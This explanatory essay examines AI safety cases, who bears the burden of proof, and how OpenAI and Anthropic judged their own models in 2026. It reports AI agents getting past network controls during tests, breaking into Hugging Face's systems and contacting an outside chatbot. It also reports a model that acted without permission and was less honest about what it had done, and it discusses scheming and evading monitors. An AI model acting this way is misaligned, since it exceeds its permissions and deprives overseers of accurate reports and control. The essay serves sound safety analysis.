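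Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but say a developer can choose all of them so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, but a helpful assistant might encourage more people to try, much as Fabien Roger argued that profitable cyber attacks would attract more attackers. A developer could allow for this by entering a high number, but someone has to decide how high. In the example, expert assessment is the evidence for both the assumptions and the parameters, so the developer still needs estimates like the ones SaferAI collected. If every estimate is pessimistic, the model may also produce false alarms that burden companies for no benefit.

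### Keeping the case valid after release

Many more people will look for weaknesses after the release than before it, and anyone who finds one may share it. The developer therefore commits to three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working while the assistant is deployed and lets the team use whatever outsiders have discovered. If the forecast risk rises above T, the developer strengthens the safeguards within one month or restricts access.

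Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary. To check whether it would be fast enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. The risk began to rise quickly but took three months to pass T, though this figure is also illustrative because it comes from example settings. A month would be far too slow if someone could cause the harm within a few days, and they leave such cases to future work.

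The default also changes at release: the assistant stays unavailable until the developer can show that it is safe, and then stays available unless someone finds that the risk is rising. A lazy red team would therefore make the assistant look safe after release. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire red teamers who own no shares in the company and to pay them bonuses for defeating the safeguards.

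### The objection from safety engineers

Advocates of AI safety cases often point to their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that this record is relevant only if AI researchers adopt the methods behind it, and they find large differences between those methods and current AI work. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case along with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, according to Feakins and colleagues, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and final tests are only one part of the argument.

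The misuse example is open to this criticism because its developer starts with a dangerous assistant and adds safeguards, whereas safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. A developer might eliminate the hazard by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Clymer and colleagues mention this option but say nobody knows how well it works.

Feakins and colleagues also found that researchers had misused safety case notation. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Reviewers need that argument because a model can fail a capability test and still be dangerous in real use.

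This dispute is partly about emphasis, since Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence of careful development can supplement tests, but as with flight software, it can't show that a failure rate is low.

### The Nimrod's safety case

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms what people had already decided. This happened with the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on a Nimrod flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

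The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturer had produced the safety case without any help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also found that the people responsible had signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, and that they had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

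The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case were supposed to prove that the aircraft was safe, but they took this for granted. The record they trusted included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and it was out of date by 2006, when the aircraft were older and the air force was using them more heavily. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because its previous models caused no disaster.

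Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his inquiry's conclusion that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted safety cases to be short and clear, and to involve the people who use the equipment. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that the armed forces or their regulator write them instead of the manufacturer. This is hard to apply to AI because the company that builds a model often also operates it.

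### Outside review, counter-arguments and confidence

If the developer has to write the safety case, someone with no stake in the release can at least try to refute it. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod inquiry to provide independent oversight, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the defence ministry's procurement organisation.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of a published AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company claimed that to do this a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini had not shown both in tests.

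Six reviewers worked on this part-time for three months. They looked for severe harm that had required no stealth and found two cases. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes of a software error. The CrowdStrike example is strong even though it was an accident, because ordinary checks that miss an accidental fault may also miss a deliberate one. The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe financial harm.

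The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case in a release decision or written it only as research. A company under commercial pressure may also be unwilling to wait three months for a review.

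Reviewers can also write out the opposing case. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Britain's defence ministry had considered and rejected the idea. Their objection is to how AI researchers use the term, and a written opposing case can be useful whatever it is called. Barrett and colleagues wrote three opposing cases against DeepMind's argument. In one they challenged its reliance on tests, and in another its reliance on human oversight. In the third they argued that nobody can justify releasing a dangerous system by examining the product alone, without the organisation and process behind it, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues say.

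Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of an argument a "defeater", and a safety case can list its defeaters in a table. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a table for a safety case involving a company called RobotCorp. One entry, marked as important and unresolved, is that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond. A safety case can still succeed with an unresolved defeater, but someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. DeepMind had also listed defeaters to its own argument, but Barrett and colleagues complained that it neither estimated the risks those defeaters left nor explained why the risks were acceptable.

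Barrett and colleagues also want developers to state how confident they are in the top claim, or at least to identify the weakest parts of the argument. Confidence can fall quickly as claims accumulate. In the misuse example, about ten claims rest directly on evidence. If the developer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% sure of all ten, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each. If one claim were false, the developer would no longer have shown that the risk is below T, though it still could be.

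Such percentages are judgements. When Barrett and colleagues assessed DeepMind's evidence, they used words such as "weak" and "moderate" because they thought numerical scores would be too subjective.

### The number behind "acceptable"

A developer can make parts of a safety case without probabilities. If a model clearly can't do something that a disaster requires, nobody has to estimate how often it would. But the safety case's objective still implies a limit on risk, even if the developer writes only that the risk is "acceptable". Clymer and colleagues (2024) give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. Buhl and colleagues use one in ten million a year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If the system is in use for one year and the two disasters are of similar size, the first limit allows 10,000 times as much risk as the second. Both figures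 are illustrations, but two developers could set limits this far apart and both call their systems acceptably safe.

The RobotCorp case states its target, one in 10,000, which makes it possible to challenge the figure. According to the table of defeaters, nobody has derived this figure or assessed how confident anyone can be in meeting it.

Some safety objectives compare risks instead of setting an absolute limit. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, often aim for their cars to be at least as safe as a human driver. An AI developer could compare a new model with its previous one, but this is reassuring only if someone has already judged the previous model's risk acceptable.

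British regulators often require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Applying this rule requires at least a rough estimate of how much each precaution reduces the risk. Feakins and colleagues think the rule can help with the risk of extinction, whose severity seems infinite. But if the harm were infinite, no finite cost would be disproportionate, and the rule would never permit a release.

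When the law requires a safety case, regulators usually set its objective. If no regulator sets one, the developer can choose it. DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues answer that until society agrees, the company has to state what scale of harm it means. A developer that sets its own risk threshold still has the burden of proof, but it decides how much it has to prove.

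## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: how two developers judged their own models

In 2026, each of OpenAI and Anthropic decided whether to train or release a model under rules it had written itself. Each company had to argue that its models were safe enough, and also judged whether its own argument had succeeded.

### Two escapes

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI realised its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

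OpenAI had relied on what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which holds that even a badly behaved model can do no harm if it can't reach anything. The argument failed during testing, before anyone had to decide about a release, so a safety case written for the release would have come too late.

A similar but smaller incident occurred on 20 September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) found a gap in the network restrictions during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

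OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have saved little time in September if people had still taken as long to give the order. To address that delay, the system now also stops a run automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

### OpenAI's rules for training

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such run continues on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The guidelines therefore put the burden of proof on the team that wants to train, but they do not yet call for a full safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star".

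The documentation covers how the team trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The documents then go to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. These leaders include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research.

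A veto rule makes it easier to stop a run than to continue it. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The rule also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, together they will stop 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). In practice the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they may well miss the same flaw.

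The default also changes during a run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express points out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out fully, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known dangers, which is the completeness problem again. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would give the company more data, because blocked attempts should be more common than successful ones.

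### "Emergent complexity"

OpenAI says it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If a more capable model can do things that earlier models could not, tests of the earlier models provide little information about it. Reactor analysts had a milder version of this problem when they extended results from two reactors to 98 others.

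OpenAI's use of many agents at once adds to the difficulty. It set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. Testing one agent, or ten, may not reveal what 10,000 will do together.

But complexity explains only part of the gap between AI and older industries. The agent in September escaped through a faulty network setting, and engineers can look for such faults without understanding how a model works. They can also rehearse how to stop a run quickly. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, blames the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care, and that AI companies need backup systems like those of nuclear plants and busy airports,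 so that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

The comparison with aviation is also less demanding than it sounds. Nobody can confirm by testing that flight software meets its required failure rates, so aircraft makers rely on careful development and on limiting what each part can do. AI companies can copy some of these practices.

OpenAI cites complexity as a reason its safety arguments can't yet be more rigorous. It allows training to continue on the best argument available, provided its leaders find that argument good enough. Someone who puts the burden of proof on developers could conclude instead that if the evidence is weak because the system is complex, the developer hasn't proved its case and should wait.

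### More evidence as access widens

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out how a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees and then to public release. A safety review at each step assesses both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Main protection | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models try to escape or reach the internet |
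| Use by employees | Model behaviour, filters and monitoring | Tests for specific failures, such as evading security limits, and replays of past programming work |
| Public release | Model behaviour, filters and investigation of misuse | More safety tests, automated attacks and a review of warnings from employees' use, with outside testing for the most capable models |

OpenAI relies on isolation early because it cannot yet trust a model's behaviour to prevent harm. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI needs more evidence about its behaviour. Giving the model real work also produces better evidence than a test can, but the company has to take some of the risk to learn how large it is.

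At both later stages, OpenAI also tests how easily people and monitoring software can spot bad behaviour. A model that writes "I will cheat" in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing anything down. If monitoring is a main safeguard, how easily misbehaviour can be spotted matters as much as how often it happens.

The layers of protection overlap, but as with the reactor's pumps, a single cause can defeat several. A model skilled enough to escape its isolation may also be able to evade the monitor. After the September escape, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking to its network, which makes a shared failure less likely there.

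OpenAI's criterion at each stage is that the protections together are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, which someone has to judge. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, "may" review these decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In September, the company called safety cases a goal to work towards, and by November it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

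### Danger that a developer cannot rule out

OpenAI has a separate policy for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels: a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

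Tests often don't settle which level a model has reached. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer treats the model as having reached the level unless the evidence shows that it hasn't, so it adds safeguards without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI was already planning this way in December 2025, when Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk.

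A simple calculation shows why this can make sense. Let p be the chance that a model has reached the level, C the cost of the extra safeguards and L the loss they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the developer should add the safeguards whenever p is above 5%, rather than wait until danger is more likely than not, when p passes 50%. Nobody can reduce p to zero, so a developer also has to decide how small it must be before the danger counts as ruled out, which the phrase leaves open.

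In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The company classified Astra as Critical at the start of September and began releasing it two days later. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of approved users.

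OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. The rating changed the question from whether Astra was dangerous to whether its safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI answered both questions itself. If every new model gets the highest rating because its risks are uncertain, the rating no longer distinguishes one model from another, and the decision to release depends entirely on the judgement about safeguards.

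Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of this threshold. It cited weaknesses that limited how well the model could stand in for an expert. Anthropic therefore treated the model as below the threshold but kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version.

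An argument from a model's weaknesses depends on the quality of the tests that found them. Mowshowitz raises this objection in *Claude Opus 5* about failures in long experiments. He writes that a competent user would not let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study, so the failure is weak evidence of what such a user could get out of it.

### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but also more likely to do things it wasn't authorized to do.

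Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview thezvi quotes, that the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI therefore based its decision to stop the release on a comparison of two models' ordinary kinds of misbehaviour. It could count how often each model misled users without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but such a comparison can't show whether GPT-6 Astra itself was safe enough.

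A few clear test failures can be enough to justify stopping a release, but a clean record is weaker evidence for allowing one, especially if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but attractive to customers, because people don't want to pay for software that misreports its own work. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further training, so it lost one release rather than the whole investment.

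### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, which it calls alignment risk. It gives the result in words:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
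| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before the Mythos models |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the earliest rating. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A later Anthropic report on Opus 4.6 uses almost the same words. It covers harmful actions by the model itself and leaves out harm that people intend.

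In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model by comparing it with Fable 5, which it judged to have a very low risk. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. This is a reasonable shortcut, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its risk report of August 2026, and kept it there for the models it released in September. It said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but didn't say that the newer models behaved worse. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural tests. Opus 5.5 still received a worse rating than Opus 5, which is what should happen if the rating reflects doubt about the tests as well as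 their results. This also suggests that the "very low" rating given to Opus 5 in July was too confident.

### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the alignment rating into eight claims and grades most of them in words. Three of them form a chain:

- It is "very unlikely" that a model has severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed.
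- Models are "unlikely" to be very good at acting covertly.
- If a model did have such misalignment, it is "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Readers can put very different numbers on these words. One might take them to mean a 1% chance of hidden misalignment, a 10% chance of strong covert abilities and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail, which multiply to 0.03%. Another might choose 10%, 30% and 45%, which multiply to 1.35%. Both could accept the rating "low", although the second result is 45 times the first.

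Both products are too low if a model that can hide its aims from testers can also hide its actions from monitors, because the safeguards would then be weakest against the models that testers had missed. Anthropic lists related doubts among the report's limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

One of the eight claims is that Anthropic's account of the possible threats is sufficient. This at least states the completeness problem openly, so critics can attack it. Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* interprets this to mean that the bad behaviour seen so far is worrying but mostly comes from models trying too hard to finish a task. The post adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the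 transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report.

Anthropic does use a number for a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. That figure measures what the models can do, not how likely a disaster is, but someone with access to the company's data could check it.

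### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The old pledge made waiting the default, but the default now depends on how close the competition is. The case for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may build the most powerful models instead, and the world may be no safer. But two companies with the same policy and similar models would both continue, even if each would have preferred that both stop. The pledge would then have no effect in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

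OpenAI made a similar point after its own pause, citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common industry standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic has also slowed down since dropping the pledge, delaying the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses show that a company can choose to wait, but not what it would do if waiting meant falling behind permanently.

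### Who checked the judgements

Both companies set their own standards, and both revised them during the year. Anthropic's August report, for instance, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds may need updating as knowledge improves, but outsiders will find it hard to tell an improvement from a concession if the company that changes a threshold also has to meet it.

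METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

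OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and reports that they can examine unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. This is much better access than METR had for its review of Anthropic's report. Apollo will send six people for four months to test four claims:

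- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any omission weakens its conclusions. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement still falls short of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes in its training guidelines.

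### Whether a rating can be proved wrong

A rating of "low" doesn't exclude any outcome. If a catastrophe happened, Anthropic could say that unlikely events sometimes occur, and years without one would be compatible with "low", "very low" or "moderate". In June, Anthropic described the alignment risk of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "low" in a document's summary but "very low" in its body, and later corrected the summary to "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). If the company had defined "very low" as, for example, less than one in 1,000 and "low" as up to one in 100, readers would have known how much the correction mattered.

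Putting a number on the risk wouldn't solve the whole problem. If Anthropic put it at 1% per model, it would need about 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe to support that claim with 95% confidence under the 3/n rule. A figure can also look more exact than the evidence allows, like the 12.8% chance of losing control in the bow-tie preprint. Verbal estimates avoid this false precision, but they make it harder to see when two people disagree.

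The claims that support the rating are easier to test. For example, a single well-documented attempt by a model to undermine its overseers while employees were using it would refute one of Apollo's four claims. Anthropic's claim about covert abilities could fail if a model secretly completed a task that the company thought it could not hide. A developer could also state in advance which findings would raise its rating, and by how much. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents, but readers could not have known beforehand that such incidents would be enough, or what would raise it further.

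## The dispute over engineering approaches to alignment: who has to show what

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each judged their own safety arguments and mostly went ahead. Some critics think no such argument can succeed yet because nobody knows how to align an advanced AI system with what people intend. In one online exchange, people who worry about AI argued over whether even safety research should stop.

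A critic of the research argued that anyone who claims they can make a potentially very dangerous system safe must prove it, whatever combination of techniques they propose. A defender agreed when it came to finished systems. If OpenAI built a very dangerous model and said certain techniques made it safe, OpenAI would have to prove it. But the defender didn't accept this standard for research, because engineers usually solve hard problems by solving easier ones first. Nobody could have landed a rocket on a barge before engineers had invented simple feedback controllers, which keep correcting a machine's course, and had seen how those controllers fail.

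The critic doubted that rockets belong in the same reference class as a machine that keeps learning and acts on its own. The critic also argued that partial progress on alignment makes models more usable, which helps companies sell them and build stronger ones. Both sides agreed that some progress is possible, but they disagreed about whether people can ever achieve enough control to prevent extinction.

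Starting with easier problems works if they resemble the hard one and if people survive the failures along the way. Rocket engineers, for example, could crash many rockets and try again. Whether safety techniques raise total risk by increasing sales depends on numbers that neither side had. Suppose a technique halves the chance of disaster per model, but companies release three times as many models because of it. The total risk then rises by about half. If companies would have released nearly that many anyway, the technique reduces the total risk. The commercial pressure to build AI is strong even without safety research.

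Exempting research is also harder for AI than for rockets. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company's staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could act against its developers during internal use, and that someone could steal it from storage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. An exemption therefore makes more sense for studying a small existing model than for training a stronger one, even if researchers call both safety research.

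### The case for burdening designers

*The Burden of Proof*, an article from *Chemical Engineering and News*, describes how the burden of proof shifted to innovators in an earlier period. People used to accept a new technology if it sold and nobody had convincingly shown that it did harm. Then they began to expect innovators to show that it had no harmful side effects, and even the makers of cars, pesticides and detergents had to defend their products. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that AI rules should follow those of high-risk industries with mature risk management, where the developer or manufacturer bears the burden of proof.

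Opponents reply that those rules came after decades of experience with the technology, and usually after it had hurt people. Congress, for example, passed the 1938 drug law after 107 deaths. But waiting for the first disaster before regulating is tolerable only if society can recover from it.

People give four main reasons for placing the burden of proof on designers. One is that designers create the risk, while most of the people exposed to it had no say. This is a good reason to make designers pay for the evidence, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough.

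Developers also have the information needed to test safety claims. Suppose a developer can test a claim for $1 million because it already has the model, the usage records and the staff, while an outsider would have to spend $20 million. If outsiders have the burden of proof, fewer people will run the test. The developer would also benefit from not investigating, because nobody can prove a danger that hasn't been investigated.

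Designers also profit from the systems they build. This is a reason to make them pay for the evidence, but also a reason to distrust the evidence they supply, so it supports outside review more than it supports leaving the whole matter to them. Customers and patients may gain more from a useful system than its designer does.

The last reason is that the harm may be irreversible. A company that wrongly delays a safe model can release it later, while nobody can undo an extinction. This reason is the most important of the four for advanced AI, but it applies only if the system might do such harm, which the two sides often dispute.

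Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof but expects them to write bad safety cases. Developers can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. A burden of proof protects people only if someone is willing to reject a weak case, and the people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case were unwilling to reject it.

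### What would count as proof?

*Shifting the burden of proof* proposes that companies show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that their models are safe. It admits that nobody can yet say concretely what evidence would be enough. One possibility is to understand fully or almost fully how a model makes decisions, including why it gives a particular output for a particular input. The paper would also leave companies to develop the tests.

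One objection is that the rule amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to pass. If officials accept less to avoid this, they might get thousands of pages that only large companies can afford to write, or proof of something easy and irrelevant, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. In the comments on *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post that makes the same proposal, one reader preferred the term "burden of evidence" and expected that in practice companies would report how hard they had tried to attack a model and that they had found no problems.

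The objection is to the standard of proof. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" may be impossible to meet today, while "more likely than not" may be far too easy to meet when the possible harm is extinction. Someone can agree that developers should bear the burden of proof and still reject both standards.

### The case for burdening critics

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment (2023)* argues that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as an AI model, a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A government that insisted on such a guarantee would have to stop people from using models directly and allow them only a narrow, controlled service. Those with full access, such as the companies' own staff, would have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

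This is a strong argument against demanding proof that a model can do no harm in any circumstances. It is a weaker argument against demanding proof of a limited claim, such as that a particular model gives novices little help with a particular weapon. Safety cases contain limited claims like this, and engineers make them when they certify a bridge for a stated load. The worry about unequal access remains, because even a limited claim may be easier to support if the company keeps the model behind a service it controls.

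Delay also has downsides. In one forum debate, a software engineer argued that advanced AI might cure disease and end natural death, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so if AI would end all death, a year's delay would result in about 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive.

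Even under this very generous assumption, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This counts only people who are already alive. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament put the risk by 2100 at 3%, so by their estimate a year's delay would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If they are right, a year's delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely. If AI can cure less than this assumes, a delay would lead to fewer deaths, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

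Another argument is that critics could have blocked almost any technology if every inventor had to prove safety first. Supporters of a "proactionary principle" conclude that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a restriction. But no experiment can show that either this principle or its precautionary opposite is correct, because each includes a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

One way to avoid blocking everything is to split the burden of proof, as some American courts do with self-defence. Critics would first have to produce some evidence of a specific danger, and designers would then have to show that their system avoids it. A participant in another debate suggested a version of this for AI. This participant thought critics had met their burden by showing that AI could be dangerous in principle, so manufacturers now had to show that each particular system is safe.

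The split leaves open how much evidence critics need at the start. The software engineer wanted a working demonstration of an AI built on current methods trying to escape from a simple simulated world, or to protect itself, without being steered towards it. That was a fair request, and the incidents of 2026 partly meet it, since OpenAI's agents got past their controls without permission. But the agents didn't try to kill anyone or take over anything permanently. The incidents therefore support a duty to show that containment works, but are much weaker evidence for predictions of extinction.

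### Which mistake costs more?

The comparison of costs and losses behind the "cannot rule out" rule also shows how the default should depend on the stakes. Again, p is the chance that a system is dangerous, and L is the loss if it is dangerous and people allow it. Blocking it causes a loss, D, only if it is safe, so blocking is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × D, or p > D/(D + L).

The losses in this table are invented and use the same arbitrary unit:

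| Situation | L | D | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are minor, and a ban would be permanent | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Faults are minor, and a ban would be brief | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Serious but recoverable harm, brief ban | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Irreversible catastrophe, brief ban | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Irreversible catastrophe, permanent ban | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

In the first row, someone who wants to block the system has to be almost certain that it is dangerous. In the fourth, someone who wants to allow it has to show that the chance of danger is below one in 10,000. As the possible harm grows and becomes harder to reverse, the default shifts towards waiting and the designers have to meet a higher standard.

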